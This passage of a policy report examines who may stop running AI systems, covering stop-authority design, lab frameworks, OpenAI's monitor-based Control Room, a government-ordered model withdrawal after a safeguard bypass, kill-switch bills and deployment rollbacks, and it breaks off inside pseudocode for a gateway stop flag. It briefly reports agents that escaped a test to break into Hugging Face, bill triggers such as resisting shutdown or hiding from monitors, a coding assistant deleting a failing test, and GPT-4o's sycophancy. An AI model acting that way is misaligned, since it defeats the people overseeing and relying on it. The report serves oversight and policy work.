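The independence assumption is optimistic, because holders may share a holiday, a time zone or a phone network. Suppose that something makes all of them unreachable one time in ten, while each still answers 80 percent of the time overall. The chance of reaching at least one of three then falls to about 90 percent, and adding more holders with the same risks cannot raise it above that. A company in that position gains more from a holder in another country, or from a second way of calling people, than from a fourth holder with the same risks.

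Giving more people the authority to order a stop also leads to more mistaken stops. Suppose a company has four real emergencies a year, and each person with stop authority orders one mistaken stop every two years. If any one of three people can order a stop, the company has 1.5 mistaken stops a year and almost always reaches someone within five minutes. If two people must both agree, mistaken stops nearly disappear, provided that the two do not make the same mistake, but in 1.4 emergencies a year at least one of them cannot be reached within five minutes. The one-person rule is therefore better whenever a late stop does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a mistaken one.

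A laboratory's hacking tests easily meet that condition, since a mistaken stop only wastes some computing time. A system that dispatches ambulances may not meet it, because a mistaken shutdown can itself kill someone. Its operator might let one person switch to a manual fallback but require two people to order a full shutdown.

With ten holders, this company could expect five mistaken stops a year, and reachability would rise by less than one percentage point. It is probably enough for three or four people to hold the authority to stop the whole service.

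Malicious stops need a different defence. An insider with a grudge, or an intruder with a stolen account, may order a stop when it would do serious harm. Requiring two people to approve every stop blocks this but brings back the 64 percent problem. A better compromise is to let one person stop the system immediately and require a second to review the order soon afterwards. Limiting how much one person can stop also limits the damage from abuse.

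### The offshore model

Workers on offshore oil and gas facilities in US federal waters have had a general right to stop dangerous work for more than a decade. The federal regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), introduced it in the rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). The current text is section 250.1930 of title 30 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

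The section requires oil companies to write procedures that give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal," to stop work or decline a task when there is an imminent risk or danger. This means anything in the workplace that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately.

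The worker who calls the stop can leave it to the person in charge of the work to carry out, and that person must make sure the work ends safely and in an orderly way. A deckhand who sees a damaged cable can therefore stop a lift without knowing how to lower the load.

One person, the holder of "ultimate work authority", decides whether the danger has passed and work can resume, and must put the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable. Under the next section, 250.1931, the company must ensure everyone always knows who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. If several facilities are working together, one person must hold it over the whole operation. Nobody held such authority across Hugging Face and OpenAI in July, when the same agents were active on both companies' systems and neither company knew it.

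The company must train new personnel in the procedure, review it at every safety meeting, and keep records of both for two years. The stop-work section does not require a record of the stop itself. An inspector can therefore check that workers learned about the right to stop work and that somebody justified each restart, but may find little about stops that workers considered and did not call.

There seems to be no public count of how often offshore workers use the right, so its effect on safety is hard to judge. As the escalator at Davis station showed, people with an unquestioned right to stop a machine may still not press the button. As a legal text, though, section 250.1930 covers most of what a company needs. It specifies who holds the right, when they may use it, the duty to obey, who makes the stop safe and who ends it.

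An AI company that copies the drilling rule will have to change the condition for stopping work, because a chatbot's mistakes rarely cause death or pollution and are more likely to lead to fraud, leaked data and break-ins. Many dangers will also be visible only to staff who can read the logs. Giving all personnel the right to order a stop will therefore be less useful than it is on a drilling deck, unless the company also tells them what its systems are doing.

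### What the laboratories have published

The leading AI laboratories publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Perez compared those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and concluded that none provides for halting a model that is already running. The frameworks deal mainly with whether to develop or release a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the main advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group can recommend anything from approving a release to strengthening protections, and that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If a model reaches the Critical level of capability, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. That promise covers training and depends on a finding about what a model could do, but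 an agent can cause a lot of harm without reaching the Critical level.

According to Perez, version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two of three scenarios about what competitors are doing. He finds only one response to unacceptable risk in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which is to withhold deployment. He describes what each company would do but does not name an officer who could order it.

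| Laboratory | Release of a new model | A model in public use | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership decides after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Response teams contain incidents; no named holder | Halt to development at the Critical level; a researcher or a monitor can end a research job |
| Anthropic (as described by Perez) | Delay in two of three scenarios | No provision | Delay to development in the same two scenarios |
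| Google DeepMind (as described by Perez) | Withheld if the remaining risk is unacceptable | No provision | No provision for a halt |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is not among the forty instruments in Perez's survey, comes closer to covering a running model. It refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for rating severity and notifying internal teams. Response teams then "take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Containment could include taking a model offline, but the framework does not say so or give any role the right to order it. It assigns legal responsibility to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, rather than to a person an engineer could call.

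It also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Perez notes that companies following the code commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model when they find its risks unacceptable. This commitment qualifies his finding for a model in public use. But the company still judges its own risks, and the commitment doesn't specify who in the company makes the decision.

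The strongest evidence against Perez's conclusion came a month after his October paper. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a researcher or a monitoring system can instruct the central system to end a job. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitoring system is a model that watches the one in training, so one AI system now has the authority to stop another.

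Control Room now provides for stopping a running model in research work at OpenAI. Because it covers only research infrastructure, there is still largely no such provision in the frameworks themselves or for models in public use. CIOL does not specify whether a researcher may end a colleague's job or only her own, and a question of this sort caused trouble in September. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system or how many of those stops were mistaken.

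A right that exists only in a product announcement is easier to withdraw than one in a framework. OpenAI has promised to present material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* to a board committee and to publish them with reasons within 30 days, but it could narrow the list of people who may use Control Room without telling anyone outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is revising the Preparedness Framework, which would be a natural place to record that right.

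OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These rules establish who can hold a model back at each review, but not who acts if a model that has passed one misbehaves at night.

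Laboratories have stopped their own work several times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and held back its largest planned run. In August it also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February and froze some training environments in April, but disclosed neither until August. Anthropic later said that it had delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, independently of any incident. OpenAI has said that its pauses hurt it competitively. So somebody in each company can stop expensive work. But the people who made these decisions had time to discuss them, so the pauses are weak evidence about who could stop a run within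 half an hour.

### Provider and deployer

Most organisations that use AI are deployers and depend on a provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the resulting question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer may stop AI inside business software.

The shop and the vendor can usually each stop a different part of the system, so both must act to be sure of stopping everything. The shop can cut its agent's access to the payment system, but the vendor's model will keep serving other shops that may have the same fault. The vendor can stop the model from answering, but refunds the agent has already requested may still go out.

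The EU AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, to build in a means of stopping the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A reviewer who can only file a ticket with another department probably lacks the necessary authority.

Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The deployer does not need the provider's permission to suspend use.

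Perez criticises the article because the deployer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspect a risk, and because the Act does not specify who may order the suspension or when use may resume. He also points out that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. A deployer therefore has to specify in its own rules who may order a suspension.

A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider. The original developer may still run the model on its servers but no longer has the provider's duties for that system, apart from cooperating with the new provider. The company responsible for acting may then be unable to switch the model off. Contracts can solve much of this problem. The shop's contract should include a phone number that the vendor answers day and night, the stops the vendor must carry out on request,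 and the conditions under which the vendor may cut off the shop without asking.

### A sample authority table

The table below is for a medium-sized company that runs a customer service on a vendor's model and tests its own agents. The times are starting points that a company should adjust to how fast its systems can do harm.

| Holder and deputy | May stop | Condition | Confirmation due | Must tell |
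|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any employee or contractor | One session or one agent | Honest belief that serious harm is close | 30 minutes | On-call engineer, at once |
| Automatic rule; on-call engineer if it fails | One session, customer, tool or test run | A threshold set in advance | 30 minutes | On-call engineer, at once |
| On-call engineer; second engineer on call | Any tool, model version or group of test runs | Continuing harm, or a serious alert that nobody has shown to be false in 30 minutes | 4 hours | Incident commander, within 15 minutes |
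| Incident commander; next commander on the rota, then on-call engineer | The whole service, or all tests | Harm that is spreading or has no clear cause | 24 hours | Safety officer and chief executive, within an hour |
| Safety officer; a named deputy | Any service, test or training run | Evidence of severe harm, even if the product's manager objects | 3 days | Board committee, within a day |
| Chief executive; chief operating officer | Anything, including permanent withdrawal | Own judgement | None | Board committee, within a day |
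| Vendor's duty desk | The company's access to the model | Dangers listed in the contract | 4 hours | On-call engineer, beforehand if possible |

A more senior holder of stop authority confirms each stop order. If nobody confirms an order, it stays in force and moves up a level. The chief executive's orders go to the board committee for review. Restarting anything larger than one session requires two people, at least one of whom is not responsible for the product. The company promises not to punish anyone for a stop ordered in good faith, and it treats a failure to report a stop as a separate matter.

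Under these rules, the responder in the September incident would have known what to do when the automatic stop failed, because the second row transfers the automatic stop's authority to the on-call engineer. Even if she had taken the full 30 minutes to check the alert, the run would have ended within about 50 minutes of the model reaching the internet.

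## Stops ordered by governments and regulators

A company can decide in advance which of its staff may stop a system, but a government may also order a stop. On 12 June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic an order that the company could carry out only by cutting off every user of its two most capable models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were versions of the same model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with classifiers that sorted requests by subject and sent any touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government.

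Someone then demonstrated a way around these safeguards. According to Perez, the Commerce Department responded with an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Axios, in a report that Perez cites, reported a 90-minute deadline for taking Fable down. The government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders know its contents mainly from Anthropic.

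Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The cyber-defenders lost access, and so did American users, whom the directive did not cover.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

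The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June and restored access on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Before that, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The classifier is evidence that the bypass was real, but not that it was dangerous enough to justify the withdrawal.

In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, after a government request that rested only on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive made explicit that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models, and it did not establish who could halt a model already in use.

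### How finely a company can divide access

An order can draw any line between users, but a company can only follow lines that its systems record.

| Line drawn by the order | What the company needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A list of accounts | One business account may serve thousands of people |
| Country | Billing or network addresses | Travellers and disguised connections |
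| Nationality | A checked identity document for each person | Slow and intrusive to collect |
| Subject of the request | A classifier | Users may find a way round it |
| Model version | Control over which version answers | Other versions may have the same fault |

If an order bars foreign nationals from using a model, blocking by country cuts off some people the order allows and misses some it bars. Suppose a model has 600,000 users in the United States, of whom 42,000 are foreign nationals, and 400,000 users abroad, of whom 4,000 are Americans. Blocking every connection from abroad cuts off those 4,000 Americans unnecessarily and leaves the 42,000 foreign nationals connected in breach of the order. Switching the model off for everyone complies fully, but it cuts off 562,000 Americans whom the order allows to stay.

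The company cannot check a million identity documents in the 90 minutes after the order arrives, because that would mean checking more than 11,000 a minute. Checking everyone beforehand would be expensive and intrusive, and the next order might divide users by age or occupation instead.

It is more practical to verify in advance the few customers for whom losing access would be dangerous, such as hospitals and network defenders. If these customers confirm which of their staff may use the model, and the company gives those people separate credentials, it can keep them connected while cutting off everyone else. The company also needs to verify its own employees and give them separate credentials, because a control on the public service doesn't stop a researcher from using the model inside the company.

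### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

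The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The computing power used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold. The bill would not cover the shop with the refund agent, but it might cover the vendor of the agent's model.

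If "technology" means a single model, the revenue test would exempt a new model until at least the year after its release, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. On that reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt throughout the June episode. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could avoid this problem by counting revenue from a whole family of models.

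A covered company must be able to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to answer requests;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system.

The Secretary can order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One type is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other types do not require any harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

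Taken literally, "loss of control" could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which is the main protection against overreaction.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act and how would it work?*, the department would not get direct access to the company's servers.

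As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its telemetry (the operating data the system records). It must also notify users and operators where it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify that the company has done so through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary must report the incident and the order to Congress.

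A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Breaking the law carries a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from a system, the higher penalty is more than 14 times that revenue. But it adds up to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from one system could find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The department can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to intervene.

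The bill does not specify when an order ends or what a company must show before restarting. Perez adds that the bill does not cover the servers, chips or power supply that a model runs on, and does not specify the sequence in which to apply its measures.

### Would a test that went wrong count?

Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), claims the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack and the problems with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but on a plain reading the bill may not cover either.

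The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July attack began in a test. Tom's Hardware concludes that such an incident would not appear to trigger the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

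There is a reasonable argument that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. Few people would describe breaking into another company's servers as structured testing. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and OpenAI could argue that the test was still running. The Secretary can revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology, but not of a covered incident, so closing this gap may take an amendment, which could end the exclusion once a system acts outside its test environment.

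The June case fails for a different reason. People got round Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody has reported that the model resisted a shutdown, hid anything or caused mass harm. A company would have to be able to suspend a pattern of use that the Secretary identified as a risk, but the Secretary could use the emergency power to make it do so only after an incident had occurred, not merely because one seemed likely.

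### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, one of several competing bills in Congress, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

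The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires an incident first, the FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary to act before harm occurs.

California has twice tried to pass a law on stopping AI systems. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to weigh the disruption a shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Under the PAUSE Act, if a user showed credible signs of suicidal thoughts or a similar crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human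 moderator had read the exchange.

| Proposal | Who decides to stop | Trigger | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | In House committee, 26 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; revisions under discussion in November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's judgement | Fast passage blocked, 16 September 2026 |
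| California SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions that it sets in advance | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California PAUSE Act | The chatbot's operator, as the law requires | Two signs of crisis in 72 hours | Not enacted |

Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, according to Feldgoise and colleagues, who also cite a House bill from Representative Kean. Five days after Newsom's order, Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon issued one requiring new safeguards for the state's AI purchases. These include considering a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. As a customer, a state can require a kill switch without having power over anyone else's use of the same model.

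Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before newly elected members take office on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then has to start again. He has some Republican support, including from Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, and House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November.

One obstacle to a wider law is disagreement over whether federal rules should replace state ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding certain obligations for AI developers. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevents states from going beyond federal standards. In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, proposed letting states keep laws that are more protective.

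### What European and Korean authorities can order

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but Perez finds that no public authority has the power to use it. Authorities have to act through the rules on selling products instead. The Act defines a recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so a recall can apply to a system that is already running.

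If a system breaks the AI Act's rules and presents a risk, the national market surveillance authority tells the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most fifteen working days. If the operator does not, the authority must act itself. It can also demand measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk, and it can restrict or recall one that persistently lacks the required paperwork.

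The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are better suited to faulty products than to emergencies. Fifteen working days is three weeks, whereas the July agents broke into Hugging Face and copied its code within three days. In a fast-moving case, the EU depends on the deployer to suspend its use of the system.

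Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Recipients of the request must comply unless there is good cause not to.

However, the Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one it was never required to build. Perez also doubts that a power spread across central government, with no organisation dedicated to it, could handle a real emergency. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

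### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez looked for stop provisions in forty laws, standards, international agreements and company frameworks. He counted a provision as binding if it gave an authority the power to order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required a system to be built so that someone could halt it. Seven of the forty had at least one binding provision.

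| Instrument | Who may or must act | What stops | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployer, human overseer, authorities | A high-risk system in use, or sale of a system or model | Risk or breach of the rules |
| Korea, Intelligent Informatization Act | Whoever an agency head orders to act | A running system or service | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI Act | Company, on the minister's order | The breach, which may mean the service | Breach found by an investigation |
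| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developer, provider, state agencies | A running system | Serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures | Provider, regulators | Illegal output, or the service | Illegal content, or refusal to correct it |
| China, measures on human-like AI | Provider, regulators | Functions, or the service | Major security threat, or refusal to correct a fault |
| California AI Transparency Act | Provider and its licensee | The licensee's use | Licensee removes the system's ability to label its output |

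Only the EU law, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide only for stopping a service or someone's use of it. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national allocation of responsibilities, because it requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident and allows state agencies to order a suspension. None of the forty coordinates a halt across the model, tools and separate servers that an agent depends on.

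The count of seven in forty partly reflects how Perez grouped the instruments. He counted thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots separately. Treating them as one would raise the share from less than a fifth to a quarter (seven in 28). He also excluded laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving, although Texas can suspend a driverless vehicle's authorisation. The survey also did not cover the export rules behind the June directive. Governments therefore have more ways to stop an AI system than the survey includes, but many come from laws written for other purposes.

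### Should governments have this power?

The June episode is a good argument for a specific law, and the two sides partly agree on this. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and Anthropic asked for a statutory process. Without such a process, a government that sees an emergency will still use whatever power it has, and the company will not know in advance what evidence it will have to respond to.

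A company may also hesitate to stop a profitable system when other people bear the harm. In most of the cases in Perez's incident data where a stop was missing, the company or regulator lacked legal authority rather than technology, although that depends on how one classifies deepfakes. A public authority that receives reports from several companies might connect events that each company sees as unrelated, which could have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face in July.

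Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That shows the idea is popular, but not that government officials would use the power well.

**Disruption.** A broad stop can hurt people who depend on the system, including those it helps protect, such as the cyber-defenders who lost Mythos 5. Supporters reply that officials can start with a narrower measure. The AI Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the general rules. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Act does not separately require weighing the disruption the order would cause. Extending the duty to emergency orders would be a simple improvement.

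Officials may order a stop on weak evidence, such as a demonstration that turns out to be minor. The bill sets no standard of proof. It provides for reconsideration, court review and a report to Congress, but only after the stop. Requiring fuller evidence before acting would make the power useless in a fast emergency. A better compromise would allow the first order on limited evidence but require a court to review it within days, even if the company does not appeal.

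A government could use a stop to punish a company it dislikes or to suppress lawful speech. Perez says China's provisions are designed to control information. The American bill requires the Secretary to consult two other officials, but all three serve the same president, so the court is the stronger check. The bill does not prevent the court from suspending an order while it considers the case.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year amid ongoing rogue agent hacks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu acknowledges that his bill as written would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. He argues for passing it anyway because advanced closed models are already carrying out unauthorised hacks.

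In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examined what a wider halt would take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Authorities would have to know where the advanced chips are and be able to monitor them or switch them off. Barnett et al. rate inspections and controls at data centres as technically ready, but location tracking and usage limits built into the chips as lacking working prototypes. Even good control of data centres might miss a small model on a private computer. A stop order is therefore most useful while one company still holds the only copy of a model, which is also a reason to protect the weights from theft.

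DW also objects that the American bill would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate. That is true, but giving the government its own switch would create another target for intruders and require officials to understand every company's systems. Penalties and inspections seem a better way to get companies to cooperate.

### Carrying out an order

Feldgoise and colleagues say that, before ordering a stop, officials must work out where the incident comes from, which control would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that control and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The company needs matching arrangements.

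The table divides a 90-minute deadline like the one Axios reported in June. The times are a suggested starting point.

| Step | Minutes | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the order | 10 | A contact who answers day and night, a deputy, and a second channel in case the first fails |
| Authenticate it | 15 | The authority's verified phone numbers, a reference number to check, and a lawyer on call |
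| Translate it into technical terms | 20 | A list showing which accounts, regions, functions and versions the company can stop separately |
| Carry it out | 25 | Staff with the right and the credentials to stop each part, and instructions to preserve the weights and telemetry |
| Check the result | 15 | Test accounts and traffic measurements outside the stopped system |
| Confirm | 5 | A prepared form and a named person who may sign it |

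A forged order could take a large service offline without any hacking, so whoever receives an order should authenticate it by calling the authority back on a number agreed in advance, never on one given in the message. If the company cannot reach the authority in time, it can begin with a step that is easy to reverse, such as refusing new users, while it keeps trying.

The June order went wrong when its legal wording had to be translated into technical steps. The lawyer and the engineer should read an order together, because a term like "any foreign national" is clear in law but may not match anything in the company's records. If the company cannot follow the order exactly, it should immediately tell the authority what it can do and how many people not covered by the order would also lose access. The official might accept a narrower stop, or may not have realised how broad the effect would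 be.

The confirmation should list what the company stopped and when, how it checked, and what is still running. It should not certify that the whole system has stopped if customers or business partners run copies that the company cannot see. Lawyers can contest the order, but under the American bill the system has to stay stopped while they do.

Deployers need to prepare as well, because an order to their vendor can cut them off even if they did nothing wrong. Bhargava says some customers are already adding terms like a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. The shop's contract could also require its vendor to tell it immediately about a government order, so that staff can take over refunds before customers complain.

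## Stopping a model service through its release and serving systems

An engineer has to carry out a stop using the deployment pipeline's controls, no matter who orders it. Suppose the vendor of the shop's refund agent has trained a new version of its model. The vendor has seven ways to stop that version between the end of testing and the moment a customer gets an answer. The speeds in the table are approximate, and some real cases have been much slower.

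| Control | What goes in | What it stops | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Test results and testers' opinions | The whole version, before any customer has it | At once | The tests miss the fault, or managers overrule the testers |
| Staged release | A growing share of users | The spread to everyone else | Minutes | The fault stays hidden until later |
| Automatic comparison | Measurements of the old and new versions | A version that does measurably worse | Minutes to weeks | It measures the wrong thing |
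| Feature flag | A setting that the running program reads | One function | Seconds to minutes | The code behind the flag is faulty |
| Request gateway | Every request, and a stop flag | New requests from some users or all | Seconds | It uses an old setting, or requests bypass it |
| Rollback | An earlier version and its settings | The new version's behaviour | Minutes to a day | The old version does not fit the current settings |
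| Full halt of inference | An order to end every running copy | Everything, including harmless use | Seconds to minutes | Copies restart, or run somewhere else |

### What a small release can detect

After the new version passes the approval gate, the vendor releases it to perhaps 1 percent of users. Software compares its error rates, speed and user ratings with the old version's, and pauses the release if the new version does clearly worse.

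A small share limits the harm, but it also limits what the comparison can detect. Suppose the service handles 100,000 sessions a day and sends 1 percent of them, or 1,000, to the new version. If the new version fails in 5 percent of sessions and the old one in 1 percent, the vendor should see about 50 failures on the first day instead of 10, which is easy to notice. But if the new version gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 sessions, the vendor has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a single case that day. For a 95 percent chance, it needs about 30,000 sessions, which takes 30 days at this share.

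An AI service can also give wrong answers while its speed and error rate look normal. *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends sending the live service a fixed set of fifty to a few hundred test questions every five or ten minutes. This can reveal a change that the company did not make, such as a supplier replacing the model without changing its name.

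### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the test scores looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns.

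User approval was a poor check for this fault, because people often like a model that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so the model would probably do well in a trial that counted the same kind of rating.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without replacing the model. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt change, which OpenAI calls "immediate action", came more than three days after the release began.

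ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had held the release at 5 percent over the weekend, it might have exposed at most about 25 million of them. It might also have learned less, since the earlier trial had given a misleading result. OpenAI has promised to let problems such as sycophancy and deception block a launch even when user trials look good. It also plans to offer some updates first to users who volunteer to give feedback.

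### Flags and gateways

The prompt change worked faster than the rollback because it altered a setting and left the model in place. A feature flag is a similar setting for a single function, which the running program reads to decide whether to use that function. Engineers can usually set it separately for each customer or region. The vendor can use a flag to turn off refunds and leave the rest of the chatbot running. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what customers will get instead, such as a form that a clerk processes the next day, so that they aren't left with an error page and no way to request a refund.

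An emergency control should work without a new release. Engineers need time to write, test and distribute a change, and if they skip steps under pressure, they may add a second fault. A standard rollback through the release system takes 20 to 40 minutes according to tianpan.co, which gives no source for the figure.

A request gateway is a program that every request passes through on its way to the model. It can check a stop flag before each request. Reading the flag from a central store every time would slow the service down, so each gateway usually keeps a copy, or cache, and refreshes it regularly:

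```
flag = STOP                  # until the first successful read
last_read = never

every 10 seconds, in the background:
    started = now
    reply = read_flag(timeout = 2 seconds)
    if reply arrived:
        flag = reply
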